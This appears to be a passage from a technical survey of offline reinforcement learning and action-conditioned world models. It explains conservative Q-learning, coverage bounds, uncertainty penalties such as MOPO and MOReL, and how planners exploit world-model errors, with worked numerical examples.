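Bootstrapping explains less of the failure than the example of the useless drug suggests. In one test, Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive network's training targets from the active network's values. The overestimates disappeared, but the gap in performance shrank only slightly. In another, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they trained the copy only to predict the total reward that followed each move, without bootstrapping or a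 maximum. The copy's predictions were accurate for common moves but not for rare ones, and a policy that picks the move with the highest predicted value will pick a bad move if its value is overestimated enough.

Training the passive network longer on the same data made it worse. More random play by the active network helped, since it added actions the log would otherwise lack. Letting the passive network play for itself helped most. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, its gap with the active network narrowed substantially, and at 50% the gap vanished. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. Other researchers had reported strong offline results on Atari, but they used logs of 200 million steps from a whole training run. These experiments used only the most recent million steps.

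### Staying near the logged actions

One remedy is to keep the program from choosing actions that the log lacks. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second network to propose actions resembling the logged ones, adjusts each proposal slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The method imitates the log if it makes one proposal without adjusting it, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. It matched or beat the policy that generated the log in all their tasks. They also prove that in a deterministic world, a version that stores Q-values in a table never does worse than that policy from any state in a log of complete episodes.

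Requiring a policy to stay close to the log can be too strict. If the doctors had picked doses at random, a policy that had to resemble theirs would also pick at random, even if one dose clearly worked best in the records. BEAR, a method Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2019, only requires the policy to choose actions that appear often enough in the log, and lets it choose the same one every time. Their error bound has one term that grows as the set of allowed actions gets larger, because the data cover those actions less well, and another that grows as the set gets smaller, because it may exclude the best action.

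A third approach, in-sample learning, never evaluates actions missing from the data, even during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it alongside constraints on behaviour as one of three main design principles.

### Lowering the value of everything else

Conservative Q-learning, from the 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, lets the program consider any action but lowers the values of those that the log supports poorly. In its basic form, it chooses the Q-values that minimise

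$$\alpha\Big(\mathbf{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbf{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over the states in the log. Here $\pi$ is the policy being learned, $\beta$ is the policy behind the log, $y$ is the bootstrapped target from the ordinary update, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part lowers the values of actions that $\pi$ favours and raises those of actions common in the log. With a table, the minimum for a logged action is

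$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the doctors gave a low dose 90% of the time and a high dose 10% of the time, and the program's policy always gives the high dose. With $\alpha=1$, the method lowers the high dose's value by 9 and raises the low dose's by 1. If the policy always gives the low dose instead, the method lowers that dose's value by only 0.11. It applies no penalty to a policy identical to the doctors'.

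If a dose never appears in the log, the squared error doesn't limit how far the penalty can lower its value. In practice, Kumar and colleagues weighted the penalty towards actions with high current values, so it weakens once an unlogged action's value is no longer high. They prove that if the penalty is strong enough, the method's estimate of its policy's value is no higher than the true value, with high probability.

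Conservative Q-learning scored 110.5 on a dataset that mixed random and expert hopping, while no other method in the 2020 comparison scored above 11.1. In the largest mazes, where a simulated ant had to combine pieces of different routes, conservative Q-learning scored about 15 and the other methods all scored 0. On some tasks with a simulated robot hand, it scored below 1, as the others did.

The program still has no information about what the unlogged actions would do. It treats them as bad, whether or not they are, just as the pessimistic universal agent treats unprecedented events. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), many conservative methods amount to planning for the worst world in a set of possible worlds.

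### What the log has to contain

The simplest way to judge a new policy from old data is to reweight the logged episodes by how likely the new policy was to produce them. Suppose the logged actions were chosen by flipping a coin between two options, and the new policy makes a particular choice at each of 30 steps. Then only about one logged episode in a billion matches the new policy at every step. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon.

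Q-values avoid this because they work with single steps. They need a log that covers the states and actions a policy visits, but not its entire episodes. The coverage coefficient measures how well the log does this:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^D(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the log. In the coin-flip example, if there is only one state, the coefficient is 2 however long the episodes are. If a policy spends half its time on something that makes up 1% of the log, the coefficient is at least 50. If the log lacks something the policy does, it is infinite. Under the right assumptions about the function class, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most of order

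$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\mathcal F$ is the set of Q-functions the program can choose from, $n$ is the number of records and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. A coefficient 50 times as large therefore requires 50 times as many records for the same accuracy.

A program that just picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs good coverage of every policy it considers, because it may pick a poorly covered policy whose estimate is high by chance. Such coverage is often impossible. A tree with two choices at each of 20 steps has more than a million paths, and no log can cover all of them with a coefficient below a million.

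Pessimism reduces the requirement to a single policy. Suppose one treatment has succeeded 800 times out of 1,000, and another has succeeded for both patients who received it. A standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.76 to 0.84 for the familiar treatment and from 0.04 to 1 for the new one. A program that compares averages picks the new treatment, but a pessimistic program picks the familiar one because it compares lower limits.

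If every interval contains the true value, the program's choice is worth at least its lower limit, which is at least as high as the best option's lower limit. The program therefore loses at most the gap between the best option's true value and that option's lower limit. If the familiar treatment is best, this gap is at most about 0.09.

Jiang and Xie give a version of this argument for whole policies. The program considers every Q-function in its class that fits the log, scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. The only coverage coefficient in the error bound is then that of the policy used for comparison. The program therefore does about as well as the best policy the log covers well, even if the log covers no others. When the log covers the best policy of all, the program comes close to that one.

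This guarantee says nothing about a better dose that no doctor gave. It also assumes more about the function class than ordinary prediction does, as an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy from 1996 shows. Suppose there are two states and every reward is 0. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. The program has one adjustable number, $w$, and gives the first state the value $w$ and the second $2w$. The correct answer, $w=0$, is available. If the log contains both states equally often, each round of updates fits $w$ and $2w$ to the target $0.99\times2w_{\text{old}}$ by least squares, which gives

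$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{3\times1.98}{5}\,w_{\text{old}}=1.188\,w_{\text{old}}.$$

Starting from 1, $w$ exceeds 30 million after 100 rounds, even with unlimited data. If 99% of the records came from the second state, where the process spends its time, each round would multiply $w$ by about 0.992, and it would shrink to zero. Many theorems rule out such cases by assuming Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Enlarging the class can break this condition, so a bigger network isn't necessarily safer.

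A cleverer algorithm would handle these two states easily, but no algorithm can handle every problem of this kind. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) considers problems where the Q-values of every policy are exact weighted sums of known features and the logged data varies well in all of those features. Even then, the number of samples needed to evaluate one given policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because errors can multiply from one step to the next. With a single step, the problem is ordinary regression, which needs only a moderate number of samples.

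### Pessimism in 2025 and 2026

Pessimism is still the standard approach. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the field's dominant design principle, and several recent papers refine it. Chen and Chen (2025) warn in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that too much pessimism can prevent improvement. They add to the update a milder term that favours imitation, and report better benchmark results than strong existing methods. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores equal to or better than those of earlier conservative methods on simulated walking and running. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic policy to other offline methods improves them. *Generalization in offline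 RL* (2026) argues that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount.

Those gains look less impressive next to plain imitation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that copying the log, without learning values, performs about as well as many popular offline methods on the D4RL benchmark, which Kumar and colleagues also used in 2020, provided the copying policy can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. Older imitation methods typically used a single bell curve over actions. If half the drivers in a log passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the most likely action under that curve was to drive into it. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action in several steps, can represent both routes. Some of the earlier advantage of learning values may therefore have come from weak imitation baselines. But copying treats good and bad records alike,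 so it offers no general way to do better than the people in the log.

Another line of work starts with a policy learned offline and improves it through a limited amount of real experience. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (October 2026) still says offline learning is vulnerable to extrapolation error because some actions are poorly represented in the data. Its method keeps a flexible pretrained policy fixed and trains only the value estimates and the rule for choosing among the actions that policy proposes. The paper also cites a 2025 result that a program can discard the original log if it begins its new one with runs of the pretrained policy. Similarly, the passive networks on Atari closed much of the gap when given a modest share of their own play.

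The case for pessimism is therefore strongest where nobody can collect new data, as in the hospital. If the hospital allowed even a few supervised trials, the program could test its highest-rated doses before anyone relied on them.

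## Learned world models asked about actions outside their training data

The hospital's program could use the records to learn what each dose does to a patient, instead of estimating values. It could then simulate treatments and pick the best. An action-conditioned world model is a neural network that predicts the next observation from past observations and an action. Robots use these models to simulate plans before moving. A useful plan often includes actions that rarely or never appear in the training data for that situation, so the network has to predict outcomes it had little or no training on.

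### What a low test error leaves open

The training data are triples of an observation $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the next observation $s_{t+1}$. Training adjusts the network $\hat T$ to minimise its average error on the $n$ logged triples, for example

$$\frac1n\sum_{t}\big\|\hat T(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

Many recent models first turn each image into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers, and then predict the next latent state. Researchers usually test the network by measuring the same error on logged triples that they kept out of training.

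Suppose a robot's operator almost always closes the gripper when it surrounds a cup, and opens it only 1% of the time. Closing it raises the cup to a height of 1, and opening it leaves the cup at 0. A network that ignores the action and always predicts 0.99 has an average squared error of about 0.01, but it predicts that the cup rises even when the gripper opens. If the operator had always closed the gripper, the network's error would be close to zero, and held-out data from the same operator would not reveal that it ignores the action.

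Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the general form of this failure. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities and $\pi$ the policy that produced the log. Where $\pi$ nearly always takes the same action, a network can fit the log by learning

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\ \approx\ \int T(s'\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)\,da'.$$

The right-hand side averages over the logged actions, so it doesn't depend on the action $a$ that somebody asks about.

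Nam and colleagues tested how much trained world models respond to actions by keeping the observation fixed, replacing the logged action with others and measuring how much the prediction changed. In four simulated tasks, predictions changed less in the regions where expert behaviour was most uniform. In one of these tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target position, and experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. A less sensitive prediction can still be correct, but one would expect this pattern from a network that partly predicts the expert's behaviour instead of the effect of the action.

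### When the logged action is a clue

A learned world model can make wrong predictions even when its log contains every action. Suppose a driver brakes hard only when she sees an obstacle that the car's camera misses, and that this happens in 10% of situations with the same camera images. In the log, an obstacle follows every hard braking, so a network trained on the camera's images will predict an obstacle whenever a plan includes hard braking. The correct probability is 10% whatever the car does. The network uses the action as evidence about the world, as joint AIXI does.

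According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), conditioning on an action gives the same prediction as intervening only when the logged action carries no information about the world that isn't already in the history. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) also requires the data to cover the action well enough.

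It is harder still to predict what another action would have done in one particular past event. Suppose a push from either the left or the right knocks a cup over half the time. A robot pushed from the left and the cup stayed up. If the cup is steady on some trials and unsteady on others, it would also have stayed up after a push from the right. If it leans to one side on each trial, a push from the right would have knocked it over. The robot pushes only once per trial, so its log would look the same in both cases.

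*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a perfect model of the logged transitions can't determine what would have happened under a different action. To get an estimate, the paper assumes that changing the action shifts the outcome by about the same amount in every event. For example, a model might predict that a cup will slide 10 centimetres when it actually slides 12. If the model predicts 15 for a harder push, the estimate for that push is 17, because whatever added the 2 centimetres is assumed to have the same effect again. The log can't confirm that the shift is the same in every event.

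### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner makes these errors more harmful because it searches for the best predicted outcome. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 possible plans reach a goal, and the model correctly predicts success for all of them. It also wrongly predicts success for 1% of the rest, or about 100 plans. The model's predictions are correct for 99% of the plans, but a planner that picks at random from the roughly 120 plans predicted to succeed fails about five times out of six.

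Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then samples 300 new sequences resembling those 30. It repeats this for 30 rounds. After each round, they ran the current plan in the simulator to see when the search stopped helping.

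In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The plan's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The planner had found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122.

The result varied a lot between systems. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of previously solved problems. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Some of the errors on Wall also came from faulty data, because the position labels in the released training set disagreed with the images.

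Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. On Wall, the planner went on to lose 37% of the problems it had solved, down from 52% without the limit. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it lost 16% with or without the limit. Only 3% of the planned actions there had been out of range, so the planner was mostly combining in-range actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

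The planner had already selected plans that the model predicted would succeed, so the model's predictions were little help in identifying those that would fail. On Wall, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 at telling failed plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Several scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did little better, reaching at most 0.63.

Tian and colleagues got better results by checking each plan against the model's predicted states. They trained a small network on the log to estimate the movement between two successive states, and the planner penalised plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. The check raised success on Wall after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. Another planner, used with a different world model, improved from 56% to 94%. This shows that a model can contain enough information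 for a good plan even when an unrestricted search leads to a bad one. The check misses errors that are consistent with the planned movement, such as a cup that wrongly stays upright when the arm passes through its position.

Planners that follow the model's gradient, adjusting the actions step by step to improve the predicted outcome, have the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that these planners push the model into rarely visited states, where small errors accumulate as each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how errors also spread within a single prediction, as a mistake in encoding an image passes to the part of the model that predicts the next state and then to the part that draws the picture.

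### Charging the planner for uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 limit this by making uncertain predictions less attractive. Both first train several networks on the same log. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the log has plenty of data and to differ where it doesn't, so the differences can be used to measure uncertainty.

*MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, reduces the reward for every simulated step:

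$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four networks predict that an unlogged action will be worth 10, 2, 7 and 1. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is about 3.7. If $u$ is that deviation and $\lambda=1$, the action's penalized value is about 1.3. If all four networks value a familiar action at about 4, its penalty is small, so the program prefers it.

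The guarantee uses the same reasoning as choosing between treatments by their lower limits. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model, and $U(\pi)$ the total of $u$ that the policy is expected to collect in the model. Assume that the two returns never differ by more than $\lambda U(\pi)$. The program chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J-\lambda U$, so for any other policy $\pi$

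$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi)-\lambda U(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\lambda U(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-2\lambda U(\pi).$$

The chosen policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. As with pessimistic Q-values, the guarantee is weak for policies that go elsewhere.

*MOReL* (2020), the other method, classifies each action in each state as known or unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it counts an action as unknown if its networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the simulation, every unknown action leads to HALT, an extra state that has a large negative reward and that the program can't leave. The planner therefore treats everything outside the logged data as a trap, much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

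The proof for *MOPO* needs an estimate $u$ that bounds the model's error, and nobody has one for a neural network. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original experiments used a heuristic, the largest noise that any of the networks predicted, and that later researchers tried others. Using disagreement between the networks as $u$ fails when they share a mistake. If every network has learned to ignore the gripper, they all predict that the cup will rise, and $u$ is close to zero even though they are wrong.

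Researchers still use the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies it to policies for physical robots.

### In range, recombined and out of range

Situations outside the training data vary widely in difficulty. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) separated them using simulated videos of simple objects. The networks received the opening frames of a video and had to generate the rest. They took no actions as input, but a ball's starting speed plays a similar role because it determines what follows.

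For a ball moving at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter network trained on three million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This is close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring velocity in the true videos. When size or speed fell outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the out-of-range error, which for a smaller network was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

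The networks seemed to copy the most similar training examples. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network shown a slow ball might predict that it would reverse direction mid-flight, apparently because a fast ball moving the other way was a closer match than the same ball continuing slowly.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made videos in which four out of eight kinds of object fall and collide, which allows 70 combinations, and kept 10 combinations for testing. Human judges found 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible when the model was trained on six combinations, and 10% when it was trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to six million, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

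Nam and colleagues tested recombination in models that take actions as input. They trained the models on expert data for four tasks, then gave them eight new tasks in which each position and action was familiar but many of the combinations were rare. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent from Push-T has to move around the block without touching it.

Every family of models tested had failures. To check whether poor vision was to blame, additional networks were trained on exact positions instead of images. When the new task only required moving through open space, these networks planned as well as before or better. When it required contact with objects, they succeeded less often, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. So part of the failure lies in predicting the effects of actions, mainly those that involve contact.

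But lower prediction error didn't always mean better plans. On a new route through the two-room world, the prediction errors of image-based models fell while their planning got worse. Planning depends on the model ranking actions correctly, which average error doesn't measure.

Recent benchmarks test the effects of actions directly. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) argues that an evaluation has to check whether changing the action changes the outcome correctly. *WorldOracle* (2026) compares seven world models with real robot recordings that begin from the same image and use the same actions. The recordings include failed attempts, which matters because a model that always shows the robot succeeding would look accurate if tested only on successes. *WorldOracle* reports that the seven models differ in their strengths and in how they fail.

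There are also signs of progress. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents videos in which its model follows action sequences absent from its fine-tuning data and distinguishes successful from failed attempts. Its developers attribute this to earlier training on a broad set of simulated robot tasks. The videos are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a significant correlation between how robot policies perform in its world model and in reality. This helps in choosing between policies, but a model can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about a particular action. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models still have difficulty combining familiar processes, scoring lower when several physical laws applied one after another than when only one did.

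### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model that had learned the true law behind its data could answer questions about cases it never saw. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts accurately has learned such a law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

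Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. With the force, one can also work out what would happen to a planet that something knocked off course, which no list of undisturbed orbits contains.

To see which regularities the transformer relied on, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task and tested how it generalised. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which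 omits distance. A comparison model given the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

A similar test with the board game Othello suggests why. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting the next move, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards with the same legal moves.

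The probe measures how a network extends a small new dataset, so it gives only indirect evidence about what this transformer would predict for a planet knocked off course. A network could also contain the right law in a form that this fine-tuning does not bring out. But the result shows that a network can predict billions of data points almost perfectly and still generalise in a way that has little to do with the law that produced the data.

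### Why a competent agent must have a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. Anyone who can see which action the agent picks for each goal can reconstruct the model.

Suppose we want to know the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. We give the agent a goal that requires it to return to $s$ and take action $a$ 100 times. It can aim to get $s'$ either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Richens and colleagues design the goals so that the agent's choice of action reveals which alternative it is pursuing. If $P=0.3$, a good agent will choose "more than $r$" when $r$ is 20, since that succeeds about 98% of the time. When $r$ is 40, it will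 choose "at most $r$". As we raise $r$, it switches at about 30, and dividing that number by 100 gives an estimate of $P$.

A less capable agent may switch a little too early or too late. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal with up to $n$ sub-goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then the error of the reconstructed probability $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

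With $P=0.3$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.07. For a rare outcome with $P=0.001$, it is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. So the agent can satisfy the bound without knowing how rare such an outcome is, just as $M$ can be wrong by a large factor about a symbol with a tiny probability.

Agents that optimize only for the next step need no such model. An agent choosing between two buttons to light a lamp only has to rank them by how likely they are to work. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent give no useful limits on any transition probability.

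The theorem can apply to an action the agent has never taken, but only if the agent would succeed when given a goal that depended on the action. That competence is most of what one would want to find out, and testing it generally means having the agent take the action. An agent in the room that pursues only the highest reward and never opens the door hasn't shown competence at goals on the other side, so the theorem can't be used to infer its beliefs about what is there.

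The theorem also assumes a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, which excludes one-way doors and traps. It requires that the agent observe the full state, which excludes the driver's hidden obstacle. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes the dependence on competence more precise by deriving guarantees for single transitions. Reliable performance on goals built around one transition shows that the agent has an accurate model of that transition, but its models of other transitions may be inaccurate.

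In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. These agents had learned from randomly chosen actions, so their data were unusually varied. The orbit transformer's only task was to predict undisturbed orbits, which doesn't require the many kinds of competence that the theorem assumes.

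### What would make the answers right

Varied data help most directly, and they needn't include every combination. Nam and colleagues show that covering the inputs each part of the world depends on can be enough. Suppose ten variables, including the action, each take ten values, which gives ten billion combinations. If the next value of each variable depends on only three of them, a model has just 1,000 cases to learn per variable. A model that has learned those cases correctly can predict combinations it has never seen. Movement through open space is like this, because a step to the right has the same effect wherever the block is. When objects touch, the effect of a push depends on the positions, shapes and movements of all of them, so the data must cover many more cases.

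Deliberate interventions add training data that ordinary behaviour leaves out. If the robot's operator opened the gripper on a random 5% of 10,000 attempts, the log would contain about 500 examples, and a network that ignored the action would have a noticeably larger error than one that used it. If a coin flip decides when the car brakes, braking also no longer indicates an obstacle that only the driver can see. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* chooses interventions with the planner, repeatedly adding the trajectories it proposes to the training data. This tests the model where its errors would do the most harm, but it requires running those actions in the world or in a trustworthy simulator.

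*PAVXploreRL* (2026) tries to train a world model on unfamiliar actions for which no video exists. It rewards the model for generating videos that are clear, consistent over time and physically plausible. This can discourage impossible outcomes, but it can't determine which of two plausible outcomes is true, such as whether a cup tips over or stays upright. It is still unknown whether watching video is enough or a model also needs to interact with the world. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this perhaps the field's most consequential open question.

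The remaining possibility is that the same simple rule governs the actions in the data and those outside it. Solomonoff's mixture favours short programs, so it would tend to extend such a rule to new cases, but a neural network has no such guarantee. Designers can build in part of the rule themselves. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates which built-in assumptions could help a transformer do the same. These assumptions must also hold for the unseen cases. If a built-in rule fits every logged action but fails for an untried one, the model will give the wrong answer for that action even though its test error stays low.
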